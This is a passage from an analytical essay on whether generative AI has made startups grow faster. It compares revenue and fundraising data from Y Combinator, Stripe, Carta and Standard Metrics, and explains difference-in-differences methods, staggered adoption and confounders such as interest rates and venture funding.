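Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, describes the same programme very differently. CNBC's *Y Combinator startups are fastest growing, most profitable in fund history* (2025) quotes him as saying in March 2025 that the batch as a whole had grown 10 percent a week for the previous nine months. Xodarap objected that Tan hadn't specified what was growing. A later interview, Mixergy's *Garry Tan*, gives the metric as revenue and compares this growth with the 2 to 4 percent a week typical of earlier batches.

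Compounded over a 12-week programme, growth of 3 percent a week increases a startup's revenue by 43 percent, while growth of 10 percent a week triples it. But most of these companies start with very little revenue. Going from $2,000 a month to $6,300 in that time is a good result for a new company, but it gives investors only a rough idea of what the company will be worth in two years.

A few large companies can also produce most of the growth if Y Combinator adds up the whole batch's revenue. Tan denies that one or two companies were responsible, but Y Combinator would have to publish the distribution of growth across companies to show that they weren't. An investor's newsletter, *YC’s Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap*, reports average weekly growth of 14 percent across the roughly 200 companies of winter 2026, one of which already had annual revenue of $27 million. The newsletter attributes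 part of the speed to founders' experience, as 24 of the batch's founders had started companies before.

Tan has an interest in these figures, because Y Combinator owns part of every company it backs and he was speaking in the week when those companies pitched to investors. But he and Xodarap could both be right. Tan's nine months began in mid-2024, so his claim covers at most one of the batches in Xodarap's one-year data and none in the two-year data. A reader of Xodarap's post suggested another way to reconcile them: if AI makes software quick to build, startups will reach their first revenue sooner, but so will their competitors, and investors will pay less for a business that is easy to copy.

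### Newer companies' revenue

The payments company Stripe has the largest body of revenue data. It reported in its annual letter for 2025 that businesses that joined that year grew about 50 percent faster than those that joined in 2024, and that twice as many reached $10 million in annual recurring revenue (subscription income at a yearly rate) within three months of launch. Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, called the change "a phase transition in 2025" in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*. Coding agents also came into wide use that year.

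Stripe earns more when its customers sell more, and it published the letter alongside an offer to buy employees' shares at a $159 billion valuation. Bort (2026) pointed out in *More startups are hitting $10M ARR in 3 months than ever before* that Stripe didn't release the underlying numbers. Those numbers matter because a doubling from 10 companies to 20 would mean much less than one from 500 to 1,000.

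These cohorts also group businesses by the date they joined Stripe, which may be years after their founding. An established company that moves its payments to Stripe in 2025 belongs to the 2025 cohort and may bring thousands of customers with it. If more such companies switched in 2025 than in earlier years, the 2025 cohort would grow faster even if new firms performed no better.

Stripe's own economists compared cohorts over a longer period in *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026). The share of businesses that took in $1 million within a year of starting on Stripe was about 30 percent higher for the 2025 cohort than for the 2023 cohort, and about three times as high as for the 2019 cohort. The 2023 cohort was therefore already about 2.3 times as likely to reach $1 million as the 2019 cohort, so the share rose by roughly 23 percent a year from 2019 to 2023 and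 14 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. By this measure, newer cohorts were doing better than older ones before generative AI could have had much effect, and the pace of improvement didn't increase afterwards. The pandemic's push towards online selling may account for some of the earlier rise.

Founding dates are more exact for companies that use Stripe Atlas, a service for incorporating a business. Carey reports in *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* that the median company incorporated in 2025 earned 39 percent more in its first six months than its 2024 counterpart. The increase was 18 percent at the 10th percentile and 52 percent at the 90th. Outside funding doesn't seem to explain the increase, because the share of companies that raised money within three months of incorporating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 percent.

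A change in Atlas's rules makes the 39 percent hard to interpret. Until January 2025, new companies couldn't take payments until they had an American tax number, and founders abroad could wait up to five months for one. Carey accepts that the change helped companies charge their first customers sooner but treats the rise in revenue as separate. If the six months run from the date of incorporation, charging sooner also raises the revenue counted. A company that can charge customers from the start of its second month instead of its third has five months of revenue instead of four, so its total is 25 percent higher even if its monthly revenue is the same.

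According to *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026), the median revenue of companies with a single founder in their first six months fell by 23 percent in 2025, while revenue at the top decile (the level that only a tenth of companies exceed) rose by 19 percent. Top-decile solo founders earned 61 times as much as the median, up from 34 times four years earlier. AI may be helping the best of these founders while also encouraging many more people to start companies that earn very little. Since solo founders are a large share of Atlas users, it isn't clear how the fall in their median revenue fits with the 39 percent rise for all companies. The 39 percent figure came out in December, so it may cover only companies from the first half of the year.

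The total revenue of a year's new companies can grow because there are more of them or because each earns more. In May 2026, Stripe's president, John Collison, said that the year's new Atlas companies were on course for five times the revenue of the previous year's (CEOInterviews, *Stripe Sessions 2026*, 2026). That increase could come from five times as many companies earning the same as before, or from two and a half times as many earning twice as much each.

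Standard Metrics collects startups' accounts for their investors. Its *2025 Year in Review* (2026), which draws on more than 10,000 companies, allows a rough check on whether 2025 was simply a good year. Among companies with annual revenue above $100 million, most of which probably started well before ChatGPT, top-decile growth doubled during 2025, from about 100 to about 200 percent a year, while median growth rose only from 19 to 22 percent. The faster growth among top older companies suggests that some of the improvement Stripe saw in its 2025 cohort was due to conditions that year rather than to when the companies were founded.

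Among the smallest companies, those with revenue below $1 million, median growth has instead been falling since 2021 and was 24 percent at the end of 2025. But Standard Metrics sorts companies by their current revenue, so a startup leaves this group once its revenue passes $1 million. If successful startups now reach that point sooner, median growth among the remaining companies will fall even if no company has slowed down.

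### Raising the next round

Carta makes software that tracks who owns shares in startups, so it can see how quickly they raise money. It sells to startups and their investors, so it benefits from a busy funding market. Walker (2026), in *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows*, followed 12,249 seed rounds (a startup's first substantial funding) to see how many led to a Series A, the next and larger round. Of the companies that raised seed money at the end of 2019, 32.6 percent had reached Series A two years later. No cohort since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30 percent.

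Xodarap cited Carta's data from mid-2025, when startups were taking longer to raise money, as evidence that they weren't growing faster. Fundraising has since sped up. In Walker's *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation*, 12.9 percent of companies that raised seed rounds in the third quarter of 2024 had reached Series A within a year, the highest share in three years. Walker (2026) also shows in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down* that the time between rounds is falling, though he thinks investors now prefer new AI companies to older startups that are still looking for money.

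That preference makes the rate at which startups reach Series A a poor measure of growth, because the rate depends on what investors want to buy as well as on how the companies are doing. The measure also counts a profitable startup that never needs a Series A as a failure, although Walker doubts that this is common.

### Why revenue and valuation disagree

A company's valuation can be written as

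valuation = annual revenue × revenue multiple

where the multiple is what investors pay for each dollar of revenue. In Xodarap's data, the average valuation after two years was 71 percent lower for recent batches than for earlier ones. If recent companies had the same revenue as their predecessors, their multiple must have been 71 percent lower as well. If they had 50 percent more revenue, it must have been 81 percent lower. Interest rates and the supply of venture money affect multiples, but a fall that large is a lot for them to explain alone, so errors in the data and differences between the companies probably account for part of the gap.

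Lower profit margins are another possible reason for lower multiples. Suppose two startups each have $10 million in revenue. One sells ordinary software and spends $2 million running it, while the other builds on a language model and pays the model's developer $7 million. The first keeps $8 million and the second $3 million, so investors should pay more for the first. Xodarap reports a rumour that Cursor was spending more to deliver its product than it charged for it.

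Investors have since become keener on AI companies. *State of Private Markets* (Walker, 2026) reports that in 2025 the median AI startup raising a Series A was valued 38 percent higher than the median non-AI one. By April 2026, the median seed valuation for AI startups had reached a record $25 million, according to *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (Walker, 2026). Repeating Xodarap's analysis today would probably produce a better result for recent batches, but some of the improvement would come from investors paying more for the same revenue.

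The sources also cover different companies. Xodarap tried to include whole batches. Stripe's *Indexing the AI Economy* (2025) found that AI startups reached revenue milestones much faster than earlier startups, but it used the top 100 AI companies on Stripe's platform. Companies chosen for their success will show impressive growth, so a fair test would compare them with the top 100 startups of an earlier period at the same age.

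Survivorship is a less visible kind of selection that occurs when failed companies drop out of the data. If five of ten equally large startups double their revenue and the other five close, the survivors have grown by 100 percent even though the group's total revenue is unchanged. Standard Metrics warns that companies that spent heavily and failed to grow have probably left its sample. Survivorship could distort comparisons between cohorts if AI makes it cheaper to start a company and to abandon it, because a newer cohort would then lose its weak companies sooner.

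Newer startups might look slower if researchers measured growth by employees instead of revenue. Carey cites Carta data showing that, among startups that hire within a year, the average time to a first hire has risen by nearly 49 percent since 2019. *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* (Walker, 2026) reports the venture firm Redpoint's finding that startups built around AI are growing at record speed with fewer people, but are spending as much as ever because payments for AI models are replacing wages.

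### Selling AI and using it

A company that sells AI can grow quickly even if AI does nothing for the companies that buy it. When Larch, the invented software company, spends $1 million on a startup's coding agent, the startup's revenue immediately rises by $1 million, whether or not Larch grows as a result. In the Mixergy interview, Tan attributes fast growth mostly to demand, saying that customers who once put off replacing their software now see an AI product and want it at once.

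The share of Atlas founders building AI companies rose from 15 percent in January 2023 to 42 percent in 2025. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 cohorts therefore partly means comparing ordinary software companies with AI vendors during a rush to buy AI.

Standard Metrics separates the vendors from other companies. It counts a company as AI only if AI is its main product, so a firm that uses coding agents all day to write accounting software is non-AI. At the end of 2025, the differences in annual revenue growth were:

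| Annual revenue | AI, median | Non-AI, median | AI, top decile | Non-AI, top decile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1–20 million | 73% | 39% | 684% | 388% |
| Above $20 million | 30% | 27% | 262% | 211% |

Among smaller companies, the typical AI vendor was growing almost twice as fast as the typical non-AI company. Among larger ones, the medians were nearly equal, and AI vendors were clearly ahead only among the fastest-growing companies. The lead among smaller companies disappeared for about 18 months and came back in late 2024. Standard Metrics argues that this looks more like the result of customers buying, pausing to review their budgets, and buying again than of AI companies being better organised. Better organisation, it argues, should have made the lead grow gradually as more AI companies matured.

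Removing AI vendors from the data helps isolate the effect of using AI. PPC Land's *US software startups accelerate ahead of Europe, Stripe data shows* describes how Stripe did this when comparing software startups in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. American startups' revenue has pulled ahead since mid-2023 even without the AI companies, so AI vendors can't explain the whole lead. But startups in London and Berlin can buy the same AI tools as startups in San Francisco, so access to AI can't explain it either. American startups may use the tools more heavily, or they may have richer customers and investors.

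## How does a difference-in-differences study compare adopters with other firms?

A difference-in-differences study compares how much adopters changed with how much other firms changed over the same period. A boom that lifts every firm equally doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes both groups by the same amount. Kharazian and colleagues applied the design to American firms' payments for generative AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard applied it to Danish workers' use of chatbots.

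### Subtracting the change at other firms

The estimate is

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

With each group's average headcount set to 100 just before adoption, adopters might be at 118 two years later and the other firms at 106. The estimate is then 18 − 6 = 12 points. It would be the same even if adopters had started out twice as large as the others, because the formula uses only changes.

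A difference in growth does matter. If adopters were already growing 4 points a year faster than the others, and would have continued to do so, then 8 of the 12 points would have appeared without AI, leaving only 4 that AI could have caused.

The method therefore depends on an assumption called parallel trends: without AI, adopters would have changed by the same amount, on average, as the comparison firms did. In symbols, following Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*,

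E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopters] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | others]

where E means the average, and Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are a firm's headcount before and after the adoption date if it never uses AI. For the adopters, Y₂(0) is the unobservable counterfactual, so no data can prove the assumption.

Whether trends are parallel can also depend on the unit of measurement. If a firm of 100 people and a firm of 1,000 both grow by 10 percent, their trends are parallel in percentage terms but not in headcount, because one adds 10 jobs and the other adds 100. Kharazian and colleagues use the logarithm of headcount, so they compare proportional growth.

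A second assumption is that firms don't react to AI before they adopt it. Suppose Larch stops hiring in October because it plans to buy coding agents in January and expects to need fewer people. Its December headcount, the "before" figure, is then already too low, so the study underestimates how much AI reduced employment.

### Checking the period before adoption

Researchers usually test parallel trends with an event-study plot, which repeats the subtraction for every month before and after adoption. The last month before adoption is the baseline, so its value is zero. Every other month's value is the gap between adopters and comparison firms in that month minus the gap in the baseline month. If the trends are parallel, the values before adoption are close to zero. If adopters were already gaining 4 points a year on comparison firms, the values would climb from −8 two years before the baseline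 to −4 one year before.

A flat line before adoption is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data may be too noisy to reveal a trend that matters. The usual check is whether any point before adoption differs significantly from zero. Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, examined 12 papers from leading economics journals that contained such plots. For each paper, he used the precision of the estimates to calculate how steep a straight-line trend would have to be for this check to catch it half the time. In the worst case, a trend that steep would produce a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95 percent confidence interval would contain the true effect only 24 percent of the time.

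Suppose a plot has one point before the baseline and one after it, both equally precise, and the treatment has no effect. A steady upward trend pushes the first point down and the second up by the same amount. If the trend has a 50 percent chance of making the first point significant, it has the same chance of making the second significant. The researcher would then find a false effect half the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

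Studies that pass the check for earlier trends can be more biased than those that fail it. Suppose AI has no effect, adopters were already gaining 2 points a year on other firms, and by chance the data understate adopters' headcount in the baseline month by 1.5 points. With accurate data, the estimates would be −2 one year before the baseline and +2 one year after. The error shifts them to −0.5 and +3.5, which hides the earlier trend and enlarges the false effect. Roth found that, for trends the check would catch half the time, passing it could increase the bias in the average effect by as much as 48 percent.

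Even a precise check can't detect a confounder that arrives at the same time as adoption, such as Larch's funding round. The line is flat until the money arrives and then rises, as it would if AI had caused the hiring. A longer record before adoption is more reassuring, according to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, partly because a difference in trends has had more time to emerge. But Roth points out that extra years may not help when recent events determine who gets the treatment. At Larch, even five flat years before adoption wouldn't rule out last month's funding round as the cause of the hiring.

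### Allowing for trends that aren't parallel

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no check for parallel trends with a calculation of how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the result. One version assumes that, in any period after adoption, the two groups drift apart by at most M̄ times their largest drift in a single period before adoption.

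Take the estimate of 12 points over two years, and suppose that the largest yearly gap in growth before adoption was 4 points. Leaving aside sampling error:

| Assumed M̄ | Most that other causes could add or subtract over two years | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 to 20 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 0 to 24 |
| 2 | 16 | −4 to 28 |

The conclusion that AI increased headcount holds as long as M̄ is below 1.5. It isn't supported if a funding boom in the adoption year could have been twice as disruptive as anything before it. Someone who knows the industry has to judge what value of M̄ is reasonable, because the calculation doesn't determine it.

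Another version, better suited to slow drifts, assumes that the yearly growth gap due to other causes can change by at most M from one year to the next. If the gap was 4 points before adoption and M is 1, other causes account for 3 to 5 points in the first year and 2 to 6 in the second. Over the two years, they explain 5 to 11 of the 12 points, which leaves 1 to 7 for AI. If M is zero, the gap due to other causes stays at 4 points a year and AI explains 4 of the 12.

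Setting M to zero means measuring each firm's deviation from its own earlier trend, which is also a common design on its own. If Larch had been growing by 12 percent a year, its trend predicts 112 employees after a year. It has 118, so the deviation is 6. If similar firms without AI were also 2 employees above their own trends because the whole industry was hiring, subtracting their deviation leaves 4.

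This design handles steady differences in growth well, but young firms seldom grow steadily. If Larch's growth would have slowed to 8 percent as it got bigger, the true counterfactual was 108, and extending the earlier trend understates AI's benefit. A related problem in labour economics is Ashenfelter's dip. People often enter job training just after their earnings have fallen, and some of the later recovery would have happened without the training. Firms may do the reverse and buy AI after an unusually good year. A trend line drawn through that year would be too steep, and the return to normal growth would look like damage from AI.

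### When firms adopt at different dates

So far everyone has adopted at once. Firms actually began paying for generative AI at different dates from late 2022 onwards, a pattern called staggered adoption. For decades the standard way to handle it was a regression with two-way fixed effects, meaning one set for firms and one for periods:

headcount = firm effect + period effect + β × adopted + error

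Here "adopted" is 1 once the firm uses AI and 0 before, and β is meant to measure the effect of AI. With two groups and two periods, β equals the result of the difference-in-differences formula, but when firms adopt at different times, it can be far from the true effect.

Consider two firms that would both have stayed at 100 employees without AI:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
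| Early adopter (from period 2) | 100 | 102 | 106 |
| Late adopter (from period 3) | 100 | 100 | 102 |

AI's effects are 2 and then 6 at the early adopter, and 2 at the late adopter. They average 3.3. The regression, however, also uses the early adopter as a comparison for the late one. Between periods 2 and 3, the late adopter's effect goes from 0 to 2 while the early adopter's goes from 2 to 6, so that comparison gives

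(2 − 0) − (6 − 2) = −2

even though AI raised employment at both firms. The regression averages this −2 with the sound comparison from periods 1 and 2, which gives +2, and arrives at β = 0.

Roth and colleagues credit Goodman-Bacon with showing that β is an average of such two-by-two comparisons, including the "forbidden" ones in which firms that have already adopted stand in for firms that haven't. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, among others, analysed the same flaw as one of negative weights. In the example,

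β = 1 × 2 − ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 0

so the larger the early adopter's long-run gain, the lower the estimate. Had that gain been 8 instead of 6, β would have been −1. The problem disappears if AI has the same effect at every firm and at every date. That is unlikely here, since staff learn to use the tools over time and the tools themselves keep improving.

Event-study plots based on the ordinary regression have a similar defect. Sun and Abraham (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, showed that the estimate for one period can include effects from other periods. They simulated 1,000 samples in which the treatment had no effect before it began and a growing positive effect afterwards. The estimate for the period just before treatment was usually negative, so a researcher would have seen a trend that didn't exist.

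Two economists have recently used AI agents to measure how often this changes conclusions. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers with two newer methods. The sign changed in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons, but only 3 to 4 percent had both a sign change and a statistically significant difference between the old and new estimates. Negative weights typically made up just 1.4 percent of the total. The newer methods also gave less precise estimates, with standard errors that were on average 9 percent larger for one method and 40 percent larger for the other.

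Proserpio (2026) repeated the exercise for business journals in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* and found more disagreement. The sign changed in 18 to 25 percent of comparisons, and in 7 to 10 percent the two estimates also differed significantly. These figures come from only about 30 papers, so one paper can shift them noticeably. Still, the disagreements were concentrated in data where units enter and leave and in designs where everyone eventually adopts. Data on firms and AI often have the first feature and increasingly have the second.

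### Comparing one cohort at a time

*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) avoids the forbidden comparisons. It builds its estimates from ATT(g,t), the average treatment effect on the treated at date t for firms that adopted at date g.

1. Sort the adopters into cohorts by adoption date, g.
2. For one cohort and one later date t, calculate the average change in headcount since g − 1, the last period before adoption.
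3. Calculate the change between the same two dates at firms that still haven't adopted by t.
4. Subtract the second change from the first.
5. Repeat for every cohort and date, then average the results with weights chosen in advance.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

ATT(g,t) = E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | adopted at g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | not adopted by t]

If the example also includes a third firm that never adopts and stays at 100, the method now recovers all three effects: ATT(2,2) = 2, ATT(2,3) = 6 and ATT(3,3) = 2. The ordinary regression's estimate also improves, from 0 to 2, because the new firm provides sound comparisons. But the estimate is still below the average effect of 3.3 because the regression gives no weight to the effect of 6. Similarly, in Hull's data, the results of one of the newer methods disagreed with those of the ordinary regression less often when more units never adopted.

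The weights in step 5 depend on what the researcher wants to know. Averaging by time since adoption produces an event study, in which the effect is 2 in the first period and 6 in the second. But the 6 comes entirely from the early adopter. If firms with the most to gain adopt first, the average effect can rise because later cohorts with smaller gains have dropped out of the average, even if no firm's gain is growing. Callaway and Sant'Anna suggest other averages, such as one for each cohort, that help to show whether this has happened.

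An alternative called imputation estimates each firm's usual outcome and the changes common to all firms in each period, using only data from firms that never adopt and from adopters before they adopt. It uses these estimates to predict what each adopter's outcome would have been without adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

Stacking is another way to make the same clean comparisons. Acharya, Shao and Xu used it in *AI and Productivity* to study 2,600 listed American firms, 518 of which installed AI products. Their data end in 2021, so they cover older AI such as machine-learning software, and the paper studies mainly patents. For each adoption year, they built a separate dataset of that year's adopters, firms that never adopted, and later adopters until they adopted. Each dataset covered up to five years on either side of the adoption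 year. They then stacked the datasets and gave each one its own firm and year effects, so a firm that adopted in 2017 never serves as a comparison for one that adopted in 2019.

Acharya and colleagues also reweighted the comparison firms so that their characteristics before adoption resembled the adopters'. Matching serves the same purpose by pairing Larch with, say, another software company of 100 people that doesn't use AI. Both techniques can balance only characteristics recorded in the data, which don't include a chief executive's ambition.

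Matching on past growth can create a false effect. Suppose adopters such as Larch typically grow 12 percent a year and non-adopters 5 percent, with luck moving individual firms above or below those rates. The non-adopters that match Larch's 12 percent are mostly firms that had a lucky year. The next year they fall back towards 5 percent while Larch keeps growing at 12, so AI appears to have added as much as 7 points. Growth in the matching year would not reveal the problem, because both groups grew at the same rate that year.

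### Never-adopters or not-yet-adopters

All of these methods need a comparison group of firms without AI. Researchers can use never-adopters, which never adopt in the data, or not-yet-adopters, which adopt later. Never-adopters are usually more numerous and remain available throughout the data, but not-yet-adopters are more likely to resemble the adopters because they eventually make the same choice.

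The difference is large in Kharazian and colleagues' data. The median adopter's headcount had grown by 6.0 percent in the year before it adopted, against 1.6 percent for never-adopters, and adopters were more than three times as likely to have venture capital behind them. The researchers checked 11 months before adoption for significant gaps in headcount, separately for firms that went on to spend little and a lot on AI per employee:

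| Comparison group | Months with a gap, low spenders | Months with a gap, high spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Never-adopters | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Not-yet-adopters with similar later spending | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Never-adopters clearly fail the test. Not-yet-adopters do much better, but the three significant gaps among high spenders are still a warning sign, because chance alone would produce about one for every 20 months checked. Some of the improvement may also reflect less precise estimates, which make real gaps harder to detect. With fewer firms to compare, the standard errors of the study's main headcount estimates are about 45 percent larger. Earlier and later adopters' average headcounts stayed close before adoption, which is better evidence that the groups are comparable than the count of significant months.

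Comparing adopters with firms that adopt later removes the question of why some firms adopt at all, but leaves the question of why they adopt when they do. If Larch buys AI in January because it has just raised money, and a rival does the same a year later, the rival doesn't show how Larch would have grown without AI, because it had no new funding that January. Even though the two firms looked alike beforehand, the study would count growth from Larch's funding as an effect of AI. When timing is this suspect, some researchers use an instrumental variable, a factor that changes adoption but affects growth only through adoption.

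The number of not-yet-adopters may also shrink with every period, as *Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) notes. After the last firm adopts, no firm is left for estimating a period's general movement, according to *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022). The two-firm example is already at that point in period 3, so without the never-adopter, only the first effect of 2 can be estimated.

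The shortage of comparison firms affects long-run estimates first. Kharazian and colleagues date adoption from the first of three consecutive months of payments, and their data end in February 2026, so the last adopters they can identify started in December 2025. To measure an effect two years after adoption, they need firms that still hadn't adopted by then, and only firms that adopted by November 2023 have any such comparison. Their two-year estimates therefore compare companies that adopted generative AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release with some of the last adopters in the data.

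Never-adopters don't run out as quickly, but those that remain become less typical. When 5 percent of firms use AI, the other 95 percent include many ordinary companies that just haven't started using it. When 80 percent use it, the rest may be firms that do very little computer work, have clients who forbid AI, or are in too much trouble to try anything new. Some firms counted as never-adopters will actually be using AI through free accounts, and others may have lost customers to adopters, so their growth no longer shows what would have happened without AI.

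By December 2025, 54 percent of the information-sector firms in Kharazian and colleagues' sample had adopted AI, compared with 11 percent in arts and entertainment. Comparison firms are therefore running out fastest among software and media companies, where paying for AI is most common. Theatres and restaurants are weak substitutes because their hiring is a poor guide to how a software company would have hired without AI.

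## Could interest rates and venture funding produce the same patterns?

Generative AI spread while interest rates were high, venture funding was falling and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Any of these conditions could make firms that use AI grow differently from firms that don't, even if AI had no effect on growth.

Interest rates and venture funding can bias estimates of AI's effect in either direction, depending on the kind of study. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can overstate AI's effect on growth, because venture-backed companies are more likely to pay for AI and also hire fast when funding is plentiful. AI can appear to reduce employment in studies that compare firms by AI exposure, because high interest rates probably hurt software companies more than restaurants, and software companies also do far more work that AI could perform.

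### Which shocks cancel out

A shock drops out of a difference-in-differences comparison only if it affects both groups equally. Otherwise it leaves

bias = shock's effect on adopters or exposed firms − shock's effect on comparison firms

Suppose AI has no effect on headcount, but higher interest rates cut it by 8 percent at exposed firms and 3 percent at the others. The study then wrongly finds that AI cut headcount at exposed firms by 5 percent. At least four changes around the time of ChatGPT's release could have affected the two groups unevenly in this way.

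Interest rates began rising in March 2022. By mid-2026 the Federal Reserve had lowered its target from the peak to between 3.50 and 3.75 percent, still far above the 2021 level. High rates do the most harm to companies that depend on outside money and expect their profits years from now, including many young software firms.

Venture funding fell as rates rose. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), published by a data company and the American venture investors' trade association, gives the total value of deals and the part that went to AI companies. Subtracting one from the other shows what was left for everyone else:

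| US venture deals, $ billion | Total | AI companies | Other companies | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 237.4 | 34% |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 152.5 | 36% |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 95.6 | 42% |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 99.4 | 54% |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 110.2 | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 56.8 | 86% |

The recovery since 2023 has gone almost entirely to AI companies. Funding for other companies is still less than half its 2021 level. A few giant companies also distort the totals. Rounds of at least $100 million made up 87.5 percent of the money in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic alone raised $65 billion. Later figures are slightly less lopsided. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts AI's share of American deal value at 82.7 percent for the first nine months of the year. Worldwide,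 AI companies took almost two thirds of the money in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

Pandemic hiring may also explain these patterns. Technology companies hired many people in 2020 and 2021, when work and shopping moved online, and some later decided they had hired too many. A company that shrank back to its normal size in 2023 looks much like one that replaced staff with a chatbot.

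A less familiar change was in how research costs were taxed. Until 2022, American companies could deduct these costs, including software developers' pay, in the year they spent the money. After that they had to spread the deduction over five years, with only a tenth deductible in the first. Suppose Larch, the invented software company, has $20 million in revenue and spends $8 million on suppliers and $10 million on developers, leaving a profit of $2 million. Under the old rule it owed 21 percent of that, or $420,000. In the first year of the new rule it could deduct only $1 million of the developers' pay, so it owed tax on $11 million. That came to about $2.3 million, more than its entire profit. The burden eased as deductions from earlier years built up, and a law passed in July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. In between, the rule made it more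 expensive to employ developers, whose occupation is one of the most exposed to AI.

### How much bias could venture funding cause?

Kharazian and colleagues' data on payments for generative AI give a sense of scale. Venture investors had backed 34.0 percent of the adopters in Kharazian and colleagues' sample and 9.5 percent of the never-adopters. Suppose a firm's growth depends on AI and on venture backing:

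growth = a + τ × adopted + γ × venture-backed + other causes

Here τ is the true effect of AI and γ is the extra growth at venture-backed firms. A researcher who leaves venture backing out of the regression will find

measured gap = τ + γ × (venture-backed share of adopters − venture-backed share of non-adopters)

The second term is omitted-variable bias. If venture-backed firms grow 20 points faster for reasons unrelated to AI (an assumed figure), it comes to

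20 × (0.340 − 0.095) = 4.9 points

AI would appear to add almost 5 points to growth even if it had no effect. This is plausible because the median adopter was already growing 4.4 points faster than the median never-adopter before adopting AI.

The sign of γ can also change from year to year. In 2021 venture-backed firms had money to hire, but in 2023 many were running short. If that made them grow 10 points more slowly than other firms, the bias would be −2.45 points and the same comparison would understate AI's benefit. A study that covers both years mixes the two errors.

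Kharazian and colleagues prefer to compare adopters with firms that adopt later, which should narrow the gap in venture backing. Recent funding rounds can still bias the comparison. If 15 percent of the firms adopting this month closed a round last month, against 5 percent of those that have yet to adopt, and a round adds 20 points to growth, the comparison overstates the effect of adoption by 2 points. Their main estimates adjust for sector but not for funding. They tried controlling for past growth and other firm characteristics, but dropped those controls because they made trends before adoption hardly any more parallel. That check can't detect a new funding round.

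### Why controlling for funding can mislead

The obvious fix is to compare firms with the same funding. Whether that works depends on why they have the money.

If the money came first and paid for both the AI and the new staff, comparing equally funded firms removes the bias. But AI can also help a firm raise money. Suppose AI directly adds 2 points to a firm's growth and raises its chance of winning a funding round by 20 percentage points, and a round adds 20 points to growth. The full effect of AI is 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 points. Comparing equally funded firms gives only 2, because it leaves out the growth from the extra funding.

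Investors may also pay more for a company because it is labeled an AI company. In the first half of 2026, the median AI company raising a Series A was valued at $83 million before the new investment, compared with $44 million for other companies, according to PitchBook-NVCA. The same publication applies the label broadly, classifying Stripe (payments), Ramp (company cards) and Rippling (personnel software) under AI and machine learning. If Larch adds a chatbot to its product, calls itself an AI company and raises money as a result, it will probably hire. Whether that growth counts as an effect of AI depends on the question being asked. It did follow from adopting AI, but it isn't evidence that AI made Larch's staff more productive, and it could disappear when investors lose interest.

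Controlling for funding can even make a useless tool look harmful. Suppose AI has no effect on growth, half of all startups use it, and half have a strong product, which adds 20 points to growth. AI use is unrelated to product strength. Investors fund any startup that uses AI or has a strong product. Among funded startups, half of the AI users have a strong product, so AI users gain 10 points on average. Every funded startup without AI has a strong product, so that group gains 20. AI therefore appears to reduce growth by 10 points. Samples that include only companies investors have picked, such as Y Combinator batches, have this problem.

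Researchers can avoid some of this by controlling only for funding that arrived before adoption. But this doesn't work when a founder raises money in October by promising investors an AI strategy and buys the tools in January. AI adopters also don't always raise more money. In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools*, Impink and Wright used a matched sample of software startups and found that those using generative AI in product development raised 15 percent less. Startups aimed at broad markets raised 30 percent more if they adopted generative AI within six months of its release. Controlling for funding could therefore raise or lower an estimate.

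### Startups whose work AI could do

Exposure-based studies compare firms or occupations with high and low exposure scores before and after ChatGPT's release, which avoids the question of who chooses to adopt AI. The main risk is that the two groups respond differently to something else, such as interest rates.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, apply this design to 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with about 11 employees each. They use LinkedIn profiles to establish who worked at each startup just before ChatGPT appeared, then calculate

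startup's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of staff × share of tasks AI could do)

If 60 percent of Larch's staff are developers with half their tasks exposed, and the other 40 percent are salespeople with a quarter exposed, Larch's score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. The researchers estimate how the score relates to headcount after ChatGPT's release, up to August 2025, with controls for each firm and for each industry and state in each quarter. The coefficient is −0.078, so headcount at a fully exposed startup fell by about 7.5 percent relative to a startup with no exposure.

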